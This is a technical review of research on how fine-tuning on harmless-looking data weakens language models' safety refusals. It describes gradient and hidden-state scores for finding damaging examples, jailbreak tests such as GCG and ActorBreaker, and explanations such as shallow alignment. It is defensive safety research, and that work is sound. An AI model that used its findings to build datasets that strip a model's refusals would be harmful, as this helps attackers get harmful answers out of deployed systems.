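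This score uses no safe examples for comparison, unlike the score of He and colleagues. When they left out the safe examples, their score ranked some of the most damaging training examples as the safest. SafeTulu may avoid this problem because it uses thousands of unsafe answers instead of ten and takes whole documents into account.

They trained several models on SafeTulu and on four alternatives: all of Tulu 3, Tulu 3 minus a random 20%, Tulu 3 minus the 20% that an automated content judge rated least safe, and Tulu 3 filtered with the two-sided gradient score. They built that score's anchors from SafeRLHF requests that had both a safe and an unsafe answer. The main safety test was GCG, an automated jailbreak that uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes it more likely to comply with a harmful request. The table gives the average ASR over three training seeds.

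| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Content judge | Two-sided gradient score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest ASR for every model, although the gradients came from a much smaller Qwen model. On the three small models, its ASR was 7 to 11 percentage points lower than full Tulu 3's. Reddy and colleagues' headline figure of "up to 22%" is the relative drop for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. On the 8-billion-weight Llama, SafeTulu beat the content judge by only 1.7 points, and each figure had a standard error of 0.6 or 0.7.

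SafeTulu also did best on ActorBreaker, a jailbreak that leads a model toward a harmful answer over several harmless-looking turns, but the gains were smaller. ASR fell from 43.0% to 36.3% for Qwen, from 42.7% to 39.7% for the small Llama, and from 47.0% to 43.3% for Olmo. These comparisons are all with models trained on the full dataset, so they don't show how much of a model's original safety the filter preserved.

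In the rerun, the two-sided score helped a little on the small Llama model and hardly at all on the small Qwen and Olmo models. The rerun may understate how well the method works, because SafeRLHF covers many kinds of harm, and He et al. had found that harmful anchors from one category worked better than a varied set.

The content judge was also at a disadvantage. It was a Qwen 3 8B model that rated each example from 0 to 5 on a general safety rubric, with points for things like profanity and financial advice without a disclaimer. Tulu 3 contains little openly harmful text, so a judge that had to remove 20% of it would also remove many harmless examples. A test with different removal rates on Llama 3.2 1B supports this.

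| Share of Tulu 3 removed | ASR, content judge | ASR, gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The judge did best at a 10% removal rate, so comparing each method at its best gives 35.0% against 30.3%, a gap of about 5 points instead of 9. At 40%, the gradient filter did slightly worse than no filter. Someone using it on a new dataset would have to train several models to find a good removal rate.

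Filtering did little harm to general ability. On the 8-billion-weight Llama, the score on MMLU Pro, a hard knowledge test, rose from 29.3% to 31.6%, and accuracy on school maths problems fell from 68.5% to 67.5%. The small Qwen model's maths accuracy rose from 52.6% to 58.1%, but the gain may be noise because the full-data runs varied so much (a standard error of 8.2 points). On a test for refusing harmless requests, SafeTulu models scored within about 4 points of the full-data models, so they didn't become safer simply by refusing everything. The two-sided filter did more harm to the small Llama, whose maths accuracy fell from 33.4% to 23.5%.

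Reddy and colleagues tested only general safety, with one target set, and three of their four models had fewer than 2 billion weights. All six authors list an affiliation with DatologyAI, a data-curation company with a commercial interest in showing that filtering data works. They released SafeTulu and a tool for building versions with other removal rates, so other groups can check the results.

### A risk score from the movement of the weights

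In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared gradients with the direction a model's weights move when it becomes unsafe, rather than with other gradients. They fine-tuned a model on 3,000 unsafe examples and subtracted the starting weights from the final ones to get a danger direction. They got a safety direction by training the same model on 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

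They then fine-tuned three chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, and measured how far the weights had moved along each direction. The weights moved steadily in the danger direction and barely moved in the safety direction. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights first moved 6.0 units in the danger direction, while its safety score, assigned by a separate model, fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0.

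Some of that movement may not be specific to danger. Wang and colleagues used supervised training on target answers for both the danger direction and the benign fine-tuning, but a different kind of training for the safety direction. The two supervised runs could share some movement regardless of what the answers contain. A direction made by supervised training on harmless answers would show how much they share for this reason.

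To score an example, they compute the weight change that one training step on it would cause, normalize the change within each weight matrix, and take its dot product with the danger direction minus its dot product with the safety direction. These are summed over all the matrices that LoRA adapts:

$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

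The hats mark directions scaled to length 1. A Taylor approximation explains what the dot products measure. If θ₀ is the starting model and θ_d the model after harmful training, then before normalization

$$\langle -\eta\, g(z),\; \theta_d - \theta_0\rangle \approx \eta\,[\ell(z;\theta_0) - \ell(z;\theta_d)]$$

An example therefore scores high if harmful training would make its answer more probable, even if the example is benign. Suppose the loss on a recipe is 1.2 for the starting model, 0.9 after harmful training and 1.1 after safety training. Harmful training lowers the loss by 0.3 and safety training by only 0.1, so the recipe scores on the harmful side.

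Normalization matters here because, as with the earlier gradient scores, it counters a bias toward short answers. Wang and colleagues trace this bias to the first token and the marker that ends an unexpectedly short answer, which both usually have a high loss. These losses average out in long answers but not in short ones. In one test, removing normalization cut the gap in ASR between the riskiest and safest examples from 68.7 points to 12.5.

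Wang and colleagues ranked each dataset by risk, took five sets of 1,000 examples from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and trained a separate model on each. For comparison, they reran the two-sided gradient score and a reward model, which rates the safety of the text without using gradients. The table gives attack success rates for Dolly, with the danger direction built from the BeaverTails dataset.

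| Model | Score | Riskiest set | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Safest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Weight-movement score | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Two-sided gradient score | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weight-movement score | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
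| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Two-sided gradient score | 56.6% | 50.4% | 35.6% | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Reward model | 67.6% | 43.3% | 18.6% | 37.8% | 20.2% |

The weight-movement score put the five sets in the right order in 10 of 12 settings, while the two-sided score and the reward model each did so in one of six. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ordered the sets correctly for other models, namely Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights. The reward model came closer on the average gap between the riskiest and safest sets, with 43.8 points against 49.9 for the weight-movement score. When the danger direction came from another dataset, Aegis, the weight-movement score's average gap was 44.5 points, about the same as the reward model's. Scoring the text with a reward model therefore finds the extremes fairly well, and the weight-movement score is mainly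 better at ordering the examples in between.

Its main weakness is the choice of starting weights. The score works well only from checkpoints where a small move in the danger direction changes safety a lot. From a less sensitive checkpoint, the riskiest set's ASR fell from 71.3% to 38.4%. Wang and colleagues usually picked the most sensitive checkpoint, but switched to a lower-ranked one when scores from the first choice didn't predict the damage consistently. By their own labels, this happened in three of the 12 settings. Choosing a checkpoint by how well its scores predict the damage makes the method look better than it would in practice, where nobody knows the damage in advance. The method also needs a harmful run, a safe run and a trial fine-tuning run before it can score anything, while SimpleLoRIF needs no additional training.

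### SEAL's two-level selection

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn which examples to keep by training on them. Each fine-tuning example zᵢ gets an adjustable weight wᵢ, and the method solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{w}\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_w), \qquad \text{where } \theta_w \text{ minimizes } \sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

The inner problem is to train a model, θ_w, on the weighted examples. The outer problem is to adjust the example weights to lower that model's average loss on a set of known safe examples.

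Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every adjustment. Shen and colleagues instead train two copies together, one on both the fine-tuning data and the safe data, and the other on the fine-tuning data alone. If an example has a loss of 1.4 in the first copy and 0.9 in the second, learning the safe data has made it harder to fit, so its weight falls. If its loss is lower in the first copy, its weight rises.

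To save memory, the experiments dropped the second copy and used only the first copy's loss. That loss doesn't distinguish difficult examples from unsafe ones, so an example that is merely difficult can lose weight too.

SEAL's test used a mixture of 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, of which it kept the top 80%. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the whole mixture, so the results are win rates, not ASRs, and 50% means no improvement. On the harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 69.3% of comparisons when trained on SEAL's selection, compared with 56.3% when examples were removed at random.

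Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours on smaller models, compared with 16 hours for fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight Merlinite model on all the data. A trained selector can be reused for later runs on the same dataset. SEAL's benefit depended on how much data it kept. With 80% of the data, SEAL improved Merlinite's safety win rate by 15.7 to 19.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning, while random selection improved it by 5.0. With 20%, random selection did just as well as SEAL (15.2 points compared with 14.2 to 14.5), perhaps because the model had less unsafe data to learn from.

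SEAL did much less when the fine-tuning data was benign. Shen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 90% of 49,900 ordinary instructions. The model won 52.6% of comparisons on the harmful instructions when SEAL chose which examples to keep, and 53.5% when examples were removed at random. So there is little evidence that SEAL can find the harmless-looking examples that SafeTulu and the weight-movement score are meant to catch.

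## Scoring examples by their hidden states

Scoring training examples by their hidden states does not require the backward passes that gradient scores need or a trained selector like SEAL's. The method takes the vector that one layer of the base model computes for each example, compares it with a reference and ranks the examples by the result. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this vector has 4,096 numbers, while a full gradient has 8 billion.

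He and colleagues matched examples to harmful anchors alone, using the final hidden state, and got uneven results. Later methods take the vector from a different layer and compare it with a different reference.

### Choosing the layer by its effect on refusals

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, looked for the layer where small changes affect refusals most. Their method, LARF, uses 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous because of a phrase like "kill time". Aligned models wrongly refuse some of these, and a slight change to the weights can alter how many. Li and colleagues multiply one layer's weights by 1 + α and count the refusals, then do the same with 1 − α. The layer's sensitivity is

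$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha) - c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the two counts. Layer 13 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the highest sensitivity in that model, 370, which means a difference of 37 refusals at α = 0.1 or 74 at α = 0.2. Layer 13 also came out on top in Llama 3.1, and layer 18 did in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

To build the reference, they took 100 harmful requests from 20 categories and paired each with a compliant answer and a refusal. They averaged the hidden states at the chosen layer within each group, which gives r_unsafe and r_safe. Each candidate example z then gets the score

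$$s(z) = \cos(r(z),\, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r(z),\, r_{\text{safe}})$$

where r(z) is the hidden state of the token that ends the answer. This is the two-sided gradient score with hidden states in place of gradients. Leaving out the refusal term made the ranking worse at both ends, as it had with gradients.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA on the 1,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly with the highest LARF scores. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top Alpaca examples raised ASR on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 3.5% to 39.0%. Random examples gave 18.5%, examples chosen by the two-sided gradient score gave 12.5%, and the 1,000 examples with the lowest LARF scores gave 0%. Across three models, two datasets and three safety tests, LARF's selection damaged safety the most in 15 of 18 comparisons and tied in one. The gradient score may have been at a disadvantage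 because it used the same 100 requests from 20 categories, and it works better with anchors from a single category.

A more realistic test gave much smaller gains. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of coding, medical and maths data, removed the 2,000 with the highest scores, and trained on the rest. This lowered the attack success rate by 0 to 6 percentage points compared with removing 2,000 at random. For Llama 3, the rate fell from 28.0% to 22.0% on the coding data, but only from 29.3% to 28.8% on the medical data. Accuracy on the tasks hardly changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering data can't fully prevent safety degradation.

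### DataShield's compliance direction

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, measure movement along a single "compliance direction" instead of similarity to two averages. To compute this direction, they took 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each answer, and subtracted the refusal average from the compliant average.

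The method chooses a layer by calculating how much of the variation along this direction lies between the two groups of answers rather than within them. A layer scores close to 1 if all compliant answers cluster at one end and all refusals at the other. This picked layer 14 for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and layer 19 for Qwen2.5, in each case exactly one layer above LARF's choice. The two searches are quite different but gave nearly the same result, and the layer numbers may even refer to the same place, because LARF reads the output of its chosen layer.

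An example's score is the distance along the compliance direction between the training answer y′ and the answer y that the base model would have given to the same request:

$$s(z) = \left(\bar h(y') - \bar h(y)\right) \cdot \hat v$$

Here h̄(y) is the average hidden state over the tokens of an answer y, and v̂ is the compliance direction scaled to length 1. Generating an answer to every request would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues replace h̄(y) with the hidden state of the request's last token.

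For example, let v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), and let the request's last token have the hidden state (0.2, 0.1), whose projection onto v̂ is 0.2. A training answer with an average hidden state of (1.0, 0.5) has a projection of 1.0, so it scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. An answer with an average of (0.5, 0) has a projection of 0.3, so it scores 0.1.

The shortcut changes what the score measures. Under the original formula, a training answer identical to the model's own would score 0, but with the shortcut it can score high. The score of 0 would fit the finding by Fraser and colleagues that training on a model's own answers does far less damage.

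Zhang and colleagues defend the shortcut with a correlation above 0.9 between average scores and GPT-4's ratings of compliance. They computed it over groups of answers, some all acceptances and others all refusals. The correlation shows that the score separates "Sure!" from "I cannot", but it is weak evidence that the score ranks individual benign examples correctly, since none of them are refusals.

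In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the compliance direction separated compliant answers from refusals whether or not the request was harmful. An ordinary helpful answer is therefore on the same side as an answer to a request for malware, so a detector would need a second measurement to tell whether the request was harmful.

### Results against gradients and content filters

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked riskiest and, separately, on the 1,000 it ranked safest. One method was an ordinary content filter that ranked examples by their probability of being unsafe according to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. Each cell in the table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, first for the model trained on the riskiest examples and then for the one trained on the safest. Before fine-tuning, the models' ASRs were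 between 9.5% and 12.8%.

| Model and dataset | Content filter | Two-sided gradient score | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 43.8% / 18.8% | 51.3% / 30.0% | 50.5% / 1.3% | 63.8% / 1.5% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 82.5% / 66.8% | 79.3% / 55.5% | 81.5% / 9.5% | 91.0% / 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 40.3% / 18.8% | 28.5% / 4.0% | 38.3% / 0.0% | 47.0% / 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 40.8% / 55.3% | 75.8% / 31.5% | 82.8% / 5.5% | 84.8% / 3.3% |
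| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 44.3% / 27.5% | 37.3% / 12.3% | 45.3% / 0.0% | 45.5% / 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 80.0% / 51.0% | 72.5% / 46.5% | 76.0% / 19.3% | 83.5% / 10.2% |

The content filter found damaging examples better than its reputation suggests, and beat the gradient score in four of the six rows. Some of that may be because Dolly isn't entirely benign. One high-risk example that Zhang and colleagues print explains how to fake a fever to get out of school. Llama Guard 3 also judged the finished models' answers, so the filter and the test would miss the same kinds of harm.

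The filter was much worse at finding safe examples. After training on the 1,000 Dolly examples it ranked safest, the models complied with 51% to 67% of harmful requests, compared with 2% to 10% after training on the examples DataShield selected. On Llama 3.1, training on the Dolly examples the filter ranked safest made the model less safe than training on those it ranked riskiest. A provider would normally use a filter to block content that scores above a threshold, not to rank a whole dataset, and few examples in Alpaca or Dolly would probably score that high.

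Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples and trained Llama 3.1 on the rest. The attack success rate (ASR) was 32.5% with DataShield, 39.5% with LARF and 52.0% with the gradient score, compared with 61.8% without filtering. Even the best result was about three times the original model's 11.0%. On Dolly, DataShield only reduced ASR from 80.5% to 47.0%.

DataShield is a preprint, and some of its results look wrong. Two rows of results for Llama 3 on Dolly also appear among the results for Qwen on Dolly, identical to the second decimal. Its random baselines on Dolly are also well below those Li and colleagues measured with nearly the same settings. The comparisons with SEAL aren't usable in either paper, because Li and colleagues report the same ASR for SEAL's riskiest and safest sets in all 18 comparisons, and most of these numbers also appear in the DataShield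 paper.

The advantage in compute is clearer. The table gives GPU-hours, the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs. The hardware and the number of examples differed between columns, so the columns aren't comparable.

| Method | Alpaca, timed by Li and colleagues | 10,000 Alpaca examples, timed by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LARF | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| DataShield | not tested | 0.5 |
| Two-sided gradient score | 12 | 3.5 |
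| GradSafe (gradients of selected weights) | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| SEAL | 48 | 80 |

Zhang and colleagues criticize LARF because its layer search takes a lot of compute. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the search requires generating about 9,200 answers of at most 32 tokens, and it has to run only once per model.

Much of the success of both scores may come from the length and format of the answers. The 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked riskiest for Llama 3 had answers of 354 tokens on average, compared with 138 for the whole dataset and 47 for the safest 1,000. Point-by-point lists made up 516 of the riskiest examples and 4 of the safest. Zhang and colleagues also found long answers at the top of their ranking. On Dolly, the high-scoring examples were mostly open-ended questions and brainstorming, while the low-scoring ones were mostly classification and information extraction.

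This could also explain why fine-tuning on the safest sets often made models safer, since a model that has learned to answer in one sentence has little room for harmful detail. A baseline that picked the longest answers would show how much the hidden states add beyond answer length, but neither paper includes one.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to character traits such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers prompt a model to act out the trait and, separately, to suppress it. A judge model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either. They then average the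 hidden states over the tokens of the remaining answers in each group and subtract the average for suppressing the trait from the average for acting it out. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden states while the model writes makes the trait stronger, so the direction has a causal effect on behavior.

To screen a dataset, someone can project the hidden states of its answers onto the malice vector and subtract the projections of the base model's own answers, as in DataShield's original formula. A large average shift toward malice predicts that training on the dataset will make the model more malicious. In principle, this could flag the insecure-code datasets that cause emergent misalignment, which a refusal-based score might miss.

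*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for the link between the direction and the behavior. Training data written in the voice of an evil character moved a model's hidden states further along the evil direction than incorrect advice did, and the trait was also stronger after training. However, the paper measured this shift by comparing the hidden states of the fine-tuned and base models, which is only possible after training, so the result doesn't establish how accurately the trait could be forecast from the data alone.

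Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors appear within the first 0.22% of the initial training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. A screening tool might therefore not need a new vector for every version of a model, though Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested steering, not data screening.

### Finding damaging examples without anchors

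All the scores above start from known examples of the bad behavior. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried to find damaging data without such examples. They computed Llama-2-7B-Chat's hidden states for the Alpaca examples and used k-means to group examples with nearby hidden states into 20 clusters. They then picked a cluster of list-style questions and fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from it.

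| Training data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples closest to harmful anchors | 40.7% | 52.3% |
| 100 examples from one tight cluster | 56.3% | 68.7% |

The figures are the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, which was 0% before fine-tuning and 75.0% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. Hsiung and colleagues describe the clustered Alpaca examples as 15.7% more damaging, which is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the clustered examples did 38% more damage on Alpaca and 31% more on Dolly.

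If examples that are similar to one another do more damage than examples close to harmful ones, closeness to harmful anchors can't be the only reason benign data weakens refusals. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to a narrow set of examples and loses some of its earlier training. If so, anchors are useful partly because they happen to pick out a narrow group, such as lists.

The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the cluster they chose consisted of lists, and He and colleagues had already used anchors to find that lists are damaging. The choice of cluster therefore drew on results from anchors. Testing several equally tight clusters in other formats would show whether the similarity or the list format does the damage.

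Similarity among examples would also be a poor sign of harmful data. A company's support conversations or a set of maths problems may cluster as tightly as the Alpaca lists, so a detector that flagged tight clusters would flag many ordinary customers.

### Similarity to the original safety data

Hsiung and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning weakens refusals more when the new task resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. Developers rarely publish that data, so the researchers aligned their own models. They trained the base Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus safety examples, which paired harmful requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers.

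For each later task, one experiment compared three sets of 5,000 safety examples: those whose hidden states were most similar to the task data, those least similar, and a random set. A separate aligned model was trained on each set and then fine-tuned on the task. The table gives the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning. SAMSum is a set of chat conversations with summaries.

| Safety examples used in alignment | Alpaca | SAMSum | 100 list examples | 100 harmful examples |
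|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar to the task | 44.7% | 39.0% | 74.3% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 random | 41.3% | 36.7% | 72.7% | 66.7% |
| 5,000 least similar to the task | 39.7% | 35.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| All 7,774 | 32.3% | 29.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |

Dissimilar safety data helped by 3 to 5 points on the benign tasks, but not when the later training data was openly harmful. The headline reduction of 10.33 points, from 80.3% to 70.0%, is for the 13-billion-weight model on SAMSum. The amount of safety data mattered more than how well it was chosen. With only 1,000 safety examples, the most similar examples also gave a lower rate on Alpaca (48.3%) than a random choice (56.3%), the reverse of the expected order.

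Hsiung and colleagues propose that a provider with several aligned models should compare a customer's data with each model's safety data and fine-tune the model whose safety data is least similar. If they are right, the same dataset could be safe for one model and damaging for another. They also recommend keeping safety data private, since an attacker could use it to design a damaging dataset. Only the developer would normally be able to make the comparison. Hsiung and colleagues caution that their reconstructed models may not behave like commercial ones, which go through several stages of alignment.

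### Which kind of similarity matters in audio models

Speech can be used to test which kind of similarity matters, because two recordings can be alike in content or in sound. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, used several measures to rank harmless spoken questions by their distance to the nearest harmful one. They fine-tuned three audio models on the closest quarter by each measure, then tested the models on harmful spoken requests.

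| Training data (a quarter of the question set) | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 4.6% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Random | 5.4% | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| Closest in meaning | 87.1% | 20.2% | 9.4% |
| Closest in sound | 34.6% | 2.9% | 23.5% |
| Closest by the model's own audio encoder | 58.1% | 14.8% | 30.1% |

Closeness in meaning was by far the most damaging for Kimi-Audio, while closeness in sound did more harm than closeness in meaning for Qwen2.5-Omni. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on the questions closest in sound made it safer than it was before. Roh and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model converts audio into input for its language model. They measured closeness in meaning by transcribing the recordings and comparing the text using a small separate model, so the best predictor for Kimi-Audio did not use the model's own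 hidden states.

The 87.1% result for Kimi-Audio depends on the test requests and the amount of training data. On a second set of harmful requests, the quarter closest in meaning gave 26.3% and a random quarter 12.8%. When Roh and colleagues trained on three quarters of the questions instead of one quarter, the random selection was more damaging on the first test, at 32.7% compared with 16.9% for the selection closest in meaning.

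## Why harmless-looking examples weaken refusals

The gradient and hidden-state scores can often find the benign examples that weaken refusals most, but they don't explain why training on a list of motivational tips would make a model more likely to help a thief. The reason matters for detection, because if harmless and harmful examples weaken refusals in the same way, training on either may leave the same trace.

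### What the flagged examples look like

When He and colleagues matched Alpaca examples by hidden state, the top examples were all lists or bullet points. When they used a gradient score, the top examples were more varied and depended on the harmful anchors. With illegal-activity anchors, 45 of the top 100 were requests for a list. With hate-speech anchors, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions.

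To test whether these formats weaken refusals by themselves, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 list requests and, separately, on 100 maths questions, picking both sets by keyword instead of by score. They also rewrote the answers in random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start.

| 100 Alpaca examples | ASR (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% (8.6) |
| Requests for lists | 39.4% (7.0) |
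| Maths questions | 56.3% (10.0) |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% (5.4) |

The answers rewritten as lists are the best evidence, because only their layout changed. They also weakened refusals more than the requests for lists did, perhaps because some Alpaca answers to such requests are plain sentences ("Mercury, Venus, and Earth").

Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns in the 20% of Tulu 3 that their gradient filter removed. The filter differed most clearly from the content judge on three maths subsets.

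| Maths subset | Removed by gradient filter | Removed by content judge |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| OpenMath 2 (GSM8K) | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| PersonaMath | 17.2% | 15.6% |

The judge rated only the text and removed nearly the same share of each subset. The gradient filter removed NuminaMath solutions containing a failed Python run at 1.71 times that subset's usual rate, and PersonaHub requests to write a Python function at 1.74 times its subset's usual rate. In PersonaMath, it tended to remove arithmetic told as a story and keep problems solved by setting up equations. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of complying immediately, but they call these patterns "suggestive rather than established".

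That caution is justified, because the filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath, and 1.71 times that rate is roughly 13%, still below the 20% it removed from Tulu 3 overall. Immediate compliance also doesn't fit the results for CodeAlpaca, a coding subset, where the filter removed abstract discussions of software architecture at 1.75 times the usual rate and runnable code slightly less often than usual. Removed examples were clearly shorter than kept ones in only six of the 11 largest subsets, so a tendency to remove short answers doesn't explain the choices either.

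The filter also removed about 40% of two subsets of safety examples, including a plain one-sentence refusal. Training on a refusal should strengthen refusals, so a high score may sometimes reflect an example's topic more than its effect. A causal test would remove only the failed Python runs, retrain the model and measure its attack success rate. Reddy and colleagues proposed this test but didn't run it.

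### The first few words of an answer

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes these openings, a problem they call shallow safety alignment.

Forcing pretrained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, to begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The reverse test gave the aligned models the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let them continue. As more tokens were supplied, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from near zero to over 50%.

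They then measured how much the aligned and pretrained models disagreed about each token of a harmful answer, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{w} p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Suppose only two openings are possible, "I" (for "I cannot") and "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the pretrained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 4.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.125, or about 1.15. Ten words into a harmful answer, the aligned model might give two possible next words probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the pretrained model might give them 0.68 and 0.32, for a divergence of about 0.001. In the real models, divergence was also much higher at the first few tokens than later.

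*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. A pretrained model can already continue an answer consistently with how it began, so safety training makes only small updates at later tokens and barely changes the model's predictions there.

Fine-tuning can undo safety training by changing the model's predictions for only the first few tokens of its answers. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss, the gradients and the change in the model's predictions were all largest at the first answer tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

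That experiment used harmful data, and the evidence for benign data is less direct. He and colleagues suggested that list examples might shift a model's opening from "I'm sorry, but..." to "1. The first step is...". The damage from their rewritten lists fits this idea, as does the damage from the 2023 "obedient agent" set, whose answers open with a promise to obey.

Qi and colleagues also designed a training objective that limits changes to the probabilities of the first tokens, and report that it makes refusals more resistant to fine-tuning attacks. The same objective could test whether shallow alignment explains why benign data weakens refusals. If fine-tuning on Alpaca lists still broke refusals while the opening probabilities on harmful requests stayed fixed, shallow alignment couldn't be the main cause.

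Another test could use a model in which the effect of safety training isn't concentrated in the openings of its responses. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding, which spreads that effect over the whole assessment. If benign fine-tuning broke this model's refusals as easily as an ordinary model's, the shallow explanation would look much weaker.

### Refusal as a route through the last layers

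Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing. They base their argument on Fisher information, which here measures how sensitive a model's refusals are to small changes in its weights.

They start from an aligned model and ask how far its answers to harmful requests drift when its weights change by Δθ. The drift is a KL divergence, so it is zero, its lowest possible value, when Δθ is zero. The slope there is also zero, and the first term that matters is quadratic:

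$$\text{drift}(\Delta\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta, \qquad \hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^\top$$

F is the Fisher matrix. Its estimate, F̂, averages over N harmful requests, and gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to request i. Each eigenvalue of F measures how sensitive the drift is to moving the weights in one direction. Moving the weights 0.1 in a direction with an eigenvalue of 200 produces a drift of ½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1.0, compared with 0.01 for an eigenvalue of 2. Guo and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness.

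They estimated a separate Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, and their argument has three steps:

1. Refusals depend on few directions. Before the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue held 49.1% of the total of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27.1% for science questions.
2. Safety training flattens the model. It lowered the sharpness for refusals by a factor of about 100 across most layers.
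3. Benign fine-tuning sharpens the last layers again. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpness of the matrix that writes the final layer's feed-forward output rose 11.2 times for refusals, while most middle layers became flatter. In a control model trained on science questions, the same matrix's sharpness for those questions rose only about 1.2 times.

They conclude that refusals depend on a narrow route near the output, which benign training disrupts.

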